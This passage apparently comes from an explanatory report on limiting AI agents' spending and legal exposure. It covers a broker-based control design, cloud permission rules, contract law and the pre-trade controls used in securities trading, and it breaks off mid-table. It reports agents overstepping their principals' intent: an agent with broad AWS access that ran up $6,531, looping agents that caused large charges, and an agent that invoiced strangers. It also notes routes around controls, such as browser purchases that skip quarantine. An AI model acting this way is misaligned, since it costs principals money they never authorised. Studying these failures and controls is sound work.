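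6. **Activate.** The broker checks whether the server, together with everything else the agent holds, would satisfy the principal's rules. If so, the agent receives a reference to the server that works only through the broker, and never sees the password.

In the $20 case, the broker would find the administrator's key when it looked up the settings and refuse to activate the server. The principal would still have paid for a server the agent can't use. The broker therefore limits the kinds of action the agent can take, but the spending cap is still needed to limit how much money is lost.

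The broker checks everything the agent holds because two resources can be acceptable separately but not together. A principal might let an agent read confidential files or publish on the internet, but not both. A simple list of permitted actions would have to include both "read" and "publish", so each purchase would pass and the agent would end up able to do both. The broker also adds up everything the agent has acquired under different permissions from the same principal, so a new permission doesn't reset the limits. The broker would activate one of the four free helpers and leave the other three in quarantine.

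A refund changes only the broker's financial record. The key still counts towards the agent's limits until there is reliable evidence that nobody can use it. Neither a statement from the agent nor the deletion of its own copy is enough. Under a limit of one key, the agent could get its $20 back but could not activate a second key while the first still worked.

The broker also checks every later use of the server, including the action, target, recipient and purpose. It then issues a single-use permit that becomes void if the rules or the server's status change before the agent uses it. How well these checks work depends on the rules. A rule that allowed invoices only to customers who had placed an order could have stopped the Qwen agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial from billing strangers, but the agent's principal would have had to think of it in advance.

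### What the guarantee assumes

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties. For example, an agent can't get round a limit by splitting an order, and a crash can't turn one purchase into two usable resources. The proofs depend on eleven assumptions, several of which are hard to meet in practice:

- Every purchase, delivery and later use goes through the broker.
- The provider's information is authentic and covers every setting that the rules depend on, or at least supports a reliable worst case.
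- The broker can tell when accounts under different names belong to the same owner.
- The provider can confirm whether an order went through, even after a lost connection.
- The last check and the action itself happen in one indivisible step, like the check and the reservation in a spending cap.

An agent that shops with a browser and a card number violates the assumption about the broker. If a seller shows a new API key on a web page or emails it to the agent, the key never enters quarantine. Zhu and Wang exclude direct internet and general command-line access from their guarantee, although many agents work that way. A principal who wanted the guarantee would have to remove these tools or route them through the broker.

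### Tests on constructed cases

The main test simulated 60 purchases of paid services, API quotas, computing, credentials and new agents. Each of these five kinds had four harmless cases and eight unsafe ones, such as delivery of a resource more powerful than the one ordered or an attempt to use a resource before it was inspected. The system accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It stopped 25 of the unsafe cases at activation, five at delivery and ten when the agent tried to use the resource. A checking program that shared none of the system's decision code reached the same result in all 60 cases and rejected all 89 records that Zhu and Wang had altered.

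Six simpler checks, each limited to information such as the amount or the mandate, accepted all 60 cases, including the 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang had designed the cases to satisfy those checks, so this outcome was certain. It illustrates their proof but does not estimate how often real payment systems fail.

A more realistic test used parts of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to send requests to the broker. The broker could start a container, an isolated environment for running software, on a local computer. Both harmless runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe runs caused an unauthorised start. In six of those, the system rejected the request before creating a container. No language model chose the actions, and the test involved no payments or outside providers.

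Like the scripted attacks on APEX, these tests can't show how often the software would stop an attack its designers had not considered. Even if the 16 unsafe runs had been a random sample of real attacks, software that missed 17% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 16.

Zhu and Wang base their general claim on the proofs rather than these counts, so it depends on the proofs' assumptions. Both are affiliated with the company Accentrust. Tests by an outside team, using its own attacks against real providers, would be better evidence.

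### How cloud companies separate the two permissions

Large cloud companies already apply part of this idea. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can attach a role, which is a set of permissions, to a machine when launching it. Software on the machine then receives temporary credentials for that role, according to AWS's *Granting Permission to Launch EC2 Instances with IAM Roles (PassRole Permission)*. Attaching a role requires a separate permission, called PassRole, so a user who is allowed to launch machines isn't necessarily allowed to give them a role's permissions.

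AWS explains the risk with the example of Alice, who has no access to her company's cloud storage. If she could pass a role with that access to another service, the service could use the storage on her behalf. An agent that may start machines but not read the storage could get around the restriction in the same way, by passing such a role to a machine it starts. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns that an administrator who enters an asterisk instead of naming a role lets the user attach any role in the account.

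Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* similarly requires one permission to create a machine and another to attach a service account, the identity that the machine's software uses. Google Cloud acknowledges that several of its services used to skip the check for the second permission, which may have given users "elevated, non-obvious permissions". Those services now require it, but the old behaviour remains for some organisations until they turn it off.

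Default settings make the $20 case plausible. According to Datadog's *GCP Compute Engine Default Service Account has overly permissive access to resources*, new machines on Google's main computing service get a default identity unless the customer chooses another. Depending on the organisation's settings, this identity may have the Editor role, which can create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services within the same project. Google advises against using such a broad role in production. An agent that rented the cheapest machine and accepted the defaults could, in some configurations, be able to delete the studio's databases.

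The cloud rules take effect before delivery. If an agent has no permission to attach an identity, and the provider enforces this for default identities too, no machine the agent starts can have one. Zhu and Wang accept this kind of guaranteed maximum in their proof as an alternative to inspection. But each company's rules cover only its own cloud. AWS can't count free accounts an agent has opened elsewhere, or tell whether another seller's key still works after a refund. Zhu and Wang would keep these rules and use the resulting decisions as evidence for the broker, which can apply one set of limits across all providers.

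### The cost of describing every delivery

The broker needs a reliable description of what each provider delivers. Zhu and Wang listed 39 pieces of information needed to approve a resource and looked for them in 32 public specifications and other items from AP2, UCP, the Model Context Protocol, the Agent2Agent protocol and the RepliBench benchmark. Of the 1,248 entries (39 for each item), 1,230 (98.6%) were unavailable. No item gave a full description, and neither did combining the items for any one kind of resource.

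These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. The audit covered four protocols and a benchmark but not the cloud companies' own interfaces, where a program can look up a server's settings. Providers also wouldn't have to supply all 39 items on the list. When Zhu and Wang sorted them for an AP2 purchase, 13 had to come from the provider, and the principal's side could work out 18 for itself.

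The checks are fast. A complete simulated purchase took a median of about two milliseconds on an Apple computer, not counting storage, network delays or the provider's own work. Most of the work is in writing a program to describe each provider's products and updating it whenever the provider changes its settings. This makes the system restrictive in much the same way as a short list of approved sellers. If the studio's agent found a cheaper hosting company, it couldn't use that company's servers until somebody had written and tested such a program.

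## Credit, leverage and contracts that exceed the cash budget

Many cloud companies bill for usage afterward, so a server that an agent rents can keep adding charges after the purchase. An agent can also sign a year-long contract, order goods on account or trade with borrowed money. In each case, the principal may owe far more than the agent has paid so far.

A principal's exposure is the most it could come to owe or lose from what an agent has already done, whether or not cash has left the account. It is the sum of five amounts:

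E = C + A + F + L + D

- C is the cash spent.
- A is the total of payments that the issuer has approved but sellers have not yet collected.
- F is the total of future payments that the agent has promised.
- L is the largest possible loss on borrowed positions, meaning investments made with borrowed money or assets.
- D is the damages the principal would owe for breaking contracts.

Each dollar counts only once. For example, if a deposit with a broker is already in C, L includes only losses beyond that deposit. A well-designed spending cap keeps C + A below a limit but does not cover F, L or D.

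### A $90 payment and a $1,080 debt

Suppose the design studio gives its agent a card capped at $100 a month, and the agent accepts a 12-month software contract at $90 a month. The issuer approves the first payment because it is below the cap. The studio has spent $90 and promised another $990, so its exposure is $1,080.

If the owner cancels the card in the second month, the issuer will decline the next payment, but the contract remains in force. The software company can demand the rest of the money and sue for it. A court might award less than $990, because many legal systems expect a seller to take reasonable steps to reduce its loss. Some consumers have a legal right to cancel, which a business such as the studio often lacks. Exposure measures the worst case, so it includes the full amount.

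A $100 monthly cap allows $1,200 of spending over a year, so an owner who planned to keep the card that long could afford this contract. Several contracts at once are a bigger problem. If ten companies each offer a free first month followed by twelve payments of $90, the agent can accept all ten offers today without using any of the cap, and the studio then owes $10,800. When the payments start, the card will pay one company and decline the other nine.

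The issuer can't prevent this by examining the payment more closely, because a plan that the studio can cancel at any time and one that binds it for a year can produce identical requests for $90. To limit exposure, the software that approves purchases would have to reserve the full $1,080 when the agent accepts the contract, much as securities brokers count unfilled orders. But an agent with a browser can accept a contract by ticking a box, and the approval software may never receive the terms.

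### Cloud bills and late alerts

In May 2026, an agent ran up a bill of thousands of dollars in about a day. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent's operator had given it full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, and other services. It then ran its setup instructions repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything.

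The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

A $100 card limit would have blocked the charge but not the debt, because the agent had already used the machines. AWS has a budgeting tool that can trigger automatic actions as well as alerts, but it relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. The overspending during such a delay is roughly

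r × d,

where r is the rate of spending per hour and d is the delay in hours. The DN42 agent spent about $270 an hour on average, so it would have used up a $100 budget in about 22 minutes. A reaction 24 hours later would have come after another $6,500 of spending.

Other runaway bills have grown much faster, although thieves caused some of them:

| What happened | Charge | Period | Average per hour |
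|---|---|---|---|
| An agent scanned DN42 from AWS | $6,531 | About a day | About $270 |
| Thieves used a small agency's AWS keys to run Claude models | $14,000 | A day | About $580 |
| A thief used a software company's key to run Google's Gemini | $82,314 | 48 hours | About $1,700 |
| An accounting agent kept trying to correct a faulty record | About $50,000 | Less than an hour | More than $50,000 |

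The thefts are relevant because an agent that holds the same keys could spend at the same rate. The accounting case is the least certain, because Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, takes it from a news report about a study by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. At that agent's rate of spending, even a ten-minute delay would cost more than $8,000.

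According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, Google AI Studio customers can set quotas that cap requests per minute or day, while Google Cloud's budget alerts only notify customers when spending reaches a chosen amount, so usage can continue until somebody acts. The software company normally spent $180 a month, but within two days it had a bill that its developers said could bankrupt it.

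Controls that act before a machine starts avoid the delay in billing data. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive machine types in the accounts that agents use. He also recommends an alert, which arrives within minutes, whenever an agent tries to launch a large machine. He argues that an agent limited to small machines "caps its own damage", but this is true only if there is also a limit on how many it can start. The DN42 agent duplicated its machines, and a hundred $5-a-month servers cost as much as one $500-a-month server.

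Prepaid credit avoids bills after use unless the account refills automatically. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex got into a loop on his computer while he was travelling. He had never set a limit on automatic top-ups, and OpenAI charged him $5 for more credit each time the balance ran low, sometimes more than 20 times a day. The charges totalled just under $500, and he got no refund. A cap of $10 per purchase would have allowed every charge, because only their total was unusual.

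Large companies have the same problem. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) reports that Databricks, a data company, found that some customers had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars on AI in a single month. Databricks was launching a product to prevent this, so it had a commercial reason to publicise such cases.

### Advertising and invoices

A daily advertising budget is often an average, not a maximum. Google Ads can spend up to twice a campaign's average daily budget on a busy day, although for most campaigns it charges no more than 30.4 times that budget in a month. If the studio's agent sets a budget of $20 a day, the studio could owe $40 for one day and $608 for the month. Advertising platforms commonly charge the card after showing the ads, so with a $500 card limit, the last $108 could remain unpaid and the studio would still owe it.

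An agent doesn't need a card to create a debt. Many suppliers let business customers order by e-mail and pay an invoice 30 days later. If the studio's agent orders 100 office chairs at $80 each on these terms, the studio's exposure rises by $8,000 as soon as the supplier accepts, but no payment request reaches the card issuer. The onion contract that Anthropic's shop agents were ready to sign would have been a similar commitment, worth $260.

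Cancelling the chair order doesn't necessarily remove the debt. If the supplier can resell the chairs for only $60 each, it may claim the $2,000 difference as damages. The $8,000 future payment then disappears from F, and the $2,000 appears in D.

### Trading with borrowed money

Leverage means controlling an investment larger than one's own deposit. With a $1,000 deposit at 20 times leverage, an agent can buy $20,000 of shares, and the broker lends the other $19,000. The loan stays the same when the price falls:

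| Fall in price | Value of the shares | Loan | What remains for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 | $19,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $18,000 | $19,000 | −$1,000 |

A 5% fall in the share price wipes out the deposit, and a 10% fall produces a $2,000 loss before interest and fees. The studio then owes the broker $1,000 unless the broker limits losses to the deposit. Brokers in the European Union and the United Kingdom must do so for ordinary customers who trade contracts for difference, a type of bet on price changes. Without such a limit, the studio could lose the whole $20,000 if the shares became worthless. A spending cap counts only the $1,000 paid to the broker.

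Brokers usually close a losing position before the deposit runs out. This protects both sides only if someone is willing to trade at a reasonable price. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns positions that were closed when no one was offering a reasonable price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Two of its customers were trading with ether borrowed from it and would have to buy ether with bitcoin to repay the loans. Quoine's own trading program normally placed most of the orders that kept the market active. After an error during a password change in April 2017, the program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, and few normal orders remained.

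The exchange's software then calculated that the two customers might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. They paid about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the customers spent about 3,093 bitcoin on ether worth about 12 bitcoin, and their bitcoin balances fell below zero.

Neither customer had chosen to buy at that price, so a rule that checked only their chosen purchases would not have helped. The possible loss also depends on the direction of the trade. Someone who buys shares can lose at most what the shares cost, but someone who borrows an asset and sells it has to buy it back later, and its price can rise without limit. In that case L is unlimited unless the broker guarantees a maximum loss.

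### Loans that last one transaction

A flash loan is a crypto loan that the borrower takes and repays within a single blockchain transaction. The lender asks for no deposit, because the network cancels the whole transaction if the borrower doesn't repay. An agent might use one like this:

1. It borrows $1,000,000 in stablecoins.
2. It buys a token at $1.00 on one exchange.
3. It sells the token at $1.01 on another, for $1,010,000.
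4. It repays the loan with a fee of, say, $500, and keeps $9,500.

In practice, purchases this large would move the prices and reduce the profit. If the price difference disappeared before the transaction, the agent couldn't repay the loan and the network would undo every step. The agent would lose only the network's processing fee, which might be a few dollars or less.

A flash loan gives the agent control of $1,000,000 for a moment with almost no exposure, so the gap between its power and its exposure is wider than in margin trading. If a separate smart contract borrows, trades and repays, the limits on the agent's wallet apply only to the small fee that the wallet pays.

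In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to buy a majority of the votes in a stablecoin project called Beanstalk and approve a proposal to transfer the project's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Because the loans were repaid immediately, even a strict limit on debts to lenders would not have prevented the theft. A limit on the principal's exposure might not prevent such harm either, because exposure includes other people's losses only if the principal has to compensate them.

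### When an agent's contract binds its principal

An agent's promise adds to its principal's exposure only if the law holds the principal to it. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A program and a person can also form one, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. A federal statute with a similar rule also covers New York.

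The drafters treated such a program as its user's tool. A contract requires intention, which they found in the way people program and use the machine. They also foresaw software that could learn and change its own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the law to it. Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law determines its terms and whether something else makes it invalid.

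UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The text that UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide covers systems that don't always respond in the same way to the same input, as language models often don't. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 5 says that a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed the software's actions.
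- Article 7 assigns an action to whoever the parties' agreed procedure says is responsible. If they have no such procedure, it assigns the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The result may be unexpected and still belong to that person.
- Article 8, which countries can leave out, sometimes prevents the other party from relying on an unexpected action.
- Article 10 says that using software is no excuse for breaking a legal rule, unless the law provides otherwise.

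A court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited when identifying the user. For the studio's agent, all three factors point to the studio, even though another company built the model.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the idea that software is legally responsible for its own actions. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages,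 or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The case is weaker authority for purchases than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and it found negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement), not a contract made by software. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it relied on. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an e-mail to a legal discussion group, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Still, the case shows that the exposure formula omits damages for false statements, which are separate from damages for breach of contract. A principal whose agent talks to customers should add them to D.

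### Mistake

A principal might try to get out of a contract by arguing that the agent made a mistake. In common-law countries, a mistake by only one side usually doesn't undo a contract unless the other side knew about it or should have known. This rule is hard to apply when both sides are programs, which was the central problem in Quoine.

Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day. B2C2, the trading company that had sold the ether, sued. Quoine argued that the two customers' contracts were invalid because of a mistake. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the customers testified that they had believed the exchange had safeguards against trades at such prices, and the trial court accepted that this belief was honest.

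The courts then had to decide what B2C2 knew. Its program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so they considered the programmer's knowledge. He had set the program to offer ether at 10 bitcoin when the exchange provided too few prices, so that the program could keep running. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* summarises the test on appeal. The mistake would have counted if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and if he had acted to take advantage of it. The relevant period ran from when he wrote the program to when the contract was made.

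The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine on this point, finding no mistake that could undo the trades and nothing in Quoine's terms that let it cancel them. Four judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would immediately have recognised a fundamental error.

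The majority's test is a poor fit for a language-model agent. B2C2's programmer could have worked out what his program would do in an empty market, but the company that trains a model doesn't know which chairs the studio's agent will order, and the studio's owner didn't program the model. A judge might consider what the owner knew when she wrote the instructions, but the case doesn't settle this. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on whose state of mind counts and decided to leave the question to judges.

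Article 8 of the model law instead bars the seller from relying on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. Suppose the studio has six employees and its agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of ten. A supplier that knows the studio well should suspect an error, but one that has received only a web order may have no reason to. If the studio knew that its agent often misread quantities, it may lose even against the first supplier.

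The dishonest airline that plants text on its website to sell a $395 ticket knows the customer doesn't expect this. But the guide records a suggestion that the rule should cover only contracts the principal would have refused or made on fundamentally different terms. The studio had authorised up to $400, so an overpayment of $85 might not qualify. Ordinary fraud law could be a better remedy.

In the US, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person who makes an error while dealing with a seller's program escape the result if the program gave no chance to correct it. The person must report the error promptly, follow the seller's reasonable instructions for returning what arrived, and not have benefited from it. An owner who types 1,000 instead of 10 on a website without a confirmation page may therefore have a defence that she lacks if her agent makes the same error.

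### Lack of authority

A principal may also argue that the agent had no permission to make the contract. This defence comes from the law on people who act for others, such as employees. An employee can bind a company when acting within the permission the company has given, or when the company's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the employee has permission. Software isn't a person with authority of its own in this sense. The model law leaves these rules in place, and they matter most for the people around the software, such as an intern who connects the studio's agent to a supplier without asking.

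Private limits give the principal little protection in a dispute, because the seller usually doesn't know about the $100 cap on the card or the instruction to buy only morning flights. If the studio has let its agent order from a supplier for months and has paid every invoice, the supplier has good reason to believe that the next order is authorized too. A limit is more useful if the seller knew about it. An airline that has checked a signed AP2 mandate for one ticket can hardly claim it thought the agent could buy two.

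A principal may have to pay for usage it never authorised. A thief ran up $82,314 of usage on the software company's stolen Gemini key, and Google's first response suggested that the charges would stand. Google cited its "Shared Responsibility Model", under which customers have to protect their own accounts. A cloud contract can make the customer responsible for any use of its keys, whether by a thief or by an agent that has exceeded its instructions.

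Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance, and banks have begun to do so in their own terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for companies that contract through software, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The studio could agree with its regular suppliers that orders above $500 and contracts longer than a month bind it only with the owner's signature. Such an agreement with the software company would prevent the $1,080 debt. This approach would not help with a seller the agent has just found online, because the agent accepts that seller's terms when it clicks "buy".

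## Checks before trading as a model: Knight Capital and after

Securities brokers dealt with software that runs up debts for its owner long before language models had payment cards. A trading program can send thousands of orders in a few seconds, and the broker is committed as soon as other traders accept them, before any cash moves. Regulators in the United States and Europe therefore require pre-trade checks, automatic tests that an order must pass before it reaches a market. These checks limit the broker's exposure, whereas a card's spending cap counts only payments.

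### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a brokerage firm, handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the loss, and its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

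Knight used a program called SMARS to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

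In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

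When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have.

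Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

The unwanted trades went into an internal Knight account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff could see them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

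Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to start Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### The rule that Knight broke

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, predates this loss, though it is commonly mistaken for a response to it. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

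The SEC wrote the rule partly to end "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends

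1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

of orders. Knight's loss followed the same pattern less than two years later, although the faulty program was the broker's own.

According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls have to be "reasonably designed" to do several things:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance
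- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates
- block trading in securities that the broker or customer isn't allowed to trade
- let only approved people and accounts use the trading systems
- send reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff immediately.

The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

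Some brokers wanted to count only completed trades towards the limit. The SEC refused and required brokers to count each order when it enters the market, because a program can create a large exposure before the first trades go through. It allowed brokers to apply a discount to orders that will probably never lead to a trade, provided they keep checking that their estimates are accurate.

The SEC also explained how to divide a limit among exchanges. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges can have a limit of $200,000 at each. If the customer uses only $50,000 at one exchange, the broker can't move the other $150,000 elsewhere, because when it checks orders for each exchange, it has to assume that the customer has reached its limits at the other four.

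Checks on price and size catch mistakes that a limit on total value misses. In another of the SEC's examples, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 accidentally orders two shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value treats them alike. Comparing the order's price with the current share price would reveal the error.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in several ways. Its firm-wide limits couldn't stop orders, and SMARS had no adequate check on the orders it sent out. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete, and its reviews hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

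### Later rules and the kill switch

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) to make the technology of the US securities markets more reliable. The SEC's *Spotlight on Regulation SCI* says the regulation also aims to improve recovery from system failures. According to a legal article on Mondaq, it covered about 44 organisations, mainly exchanges and similar trading systems. The SEC declined to extend it to brokers in general, so a firm like Knight was still subject mainly to the 2010 rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) reported that the SEC's chair had asked staff whether brokers should face similar requirements. The SEC proposed including the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

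European Union rules cover the trading programs themselves in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade with algorithms. Before a firm starts using an algorithm, it must set limits on the number of securities and markets the algorithm can trade, and on the price, value and number of its orders. The firm must also have automatic alerts that go off within five seconds of a problem.

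RTS 6 also requires the system to switch itself off after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, so a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped the faulty server in about seven seconds. A five-second alert would have arrived after some 7,400 trades, and it would have helped only if somebody had known what to do.

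Firms must also have a kill switch, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". It lets a firm immediately cancel any or all orders that haven't yet led to a trade. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, adds that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any group of them, though a firm with several trading systems doesn't need a single button. A parallel regulation, available on Better Regulation, requires exchanges to have kill switches too and to limit how many orders each member sends per second.

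A kill switch can't undo a completed trade. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have prevented 35 minutes of further trading but would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

An error at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022 tested many of these controls at once. A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares (a group of orders in different stocks), but typed 58 million into the order form's box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the basket's value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

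The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader didn't notice. A data feed had failed, and the software used −1 in place of the missing index price. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. Most were soft blocks, which a trader could override. The trader overrode all of them without scrolling down. The few hard blocks, which nobody on the trading desk could override, stopped the largest orders. The rest of the basket went on to Citigroup's trading algorithm:

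| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled the basket | Part of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

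Citigroup's systems stopped $255 billion, or 57% of the basket, before the algorithm received it. Of that, $7 billion was stopped partly by luck, since 2 May was a public holiday in the UK and some markets were closed. Citigroup sold little of the remaining $189 billion, mainly because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. The trader saw an unexpected position on another screen and cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after submitting it. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the sales starting.

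The main hard block stopped any order above $2 billion in a single stock, but the 291 orders that passed both hard blocks were worth $196 billion together. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk didn't have one. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole basket. The London system had a soft block on the total, set at $100 million, but because of the missing data its warning didn't give the basket's value.

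Monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of UK banks, another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

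The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### Have the rules made such errors rarer?

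Neither case shows how often pre-trade checks succeed. A before-and-after comparison would need records of errors at many firms, including errors that the checks caught, and firms seldom publish these. Markets and trading software have also changed since 2010, so a fall in errors might have other causes.

The Citigroup case is direct evidence that a hard limit can stop a mistaken order. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, even though its mistaken basket was worth more than 60 times Knight's unwanted positions. But the loss was also kept down because the algorithm traded slowly and the trader noticed the error.

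The cases suggest that firms do not always comply well with such rules. When the rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they were adequate, largely by listing existing controls and confirming that each worked as intended. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The PRA and Citigroup's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls from 2018 onwards.

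Both regulators took their first enforcement action only after an accident that disturbed the market. A yearly certificate is better evidence if someone has tried to break the controls. The *Market Access Rule* page of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

A limit can also cause a loss by stopping only part of a plan. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit per order. Staff saw the rejected purchase and split it in two, but they didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price. It lost $2.7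 million when the price fell back the next morning.

### Applying the rules to an agent's purchases

Most of the requirements have a rough equivalent for an agent that spends money:

| Requirement for trading firms | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
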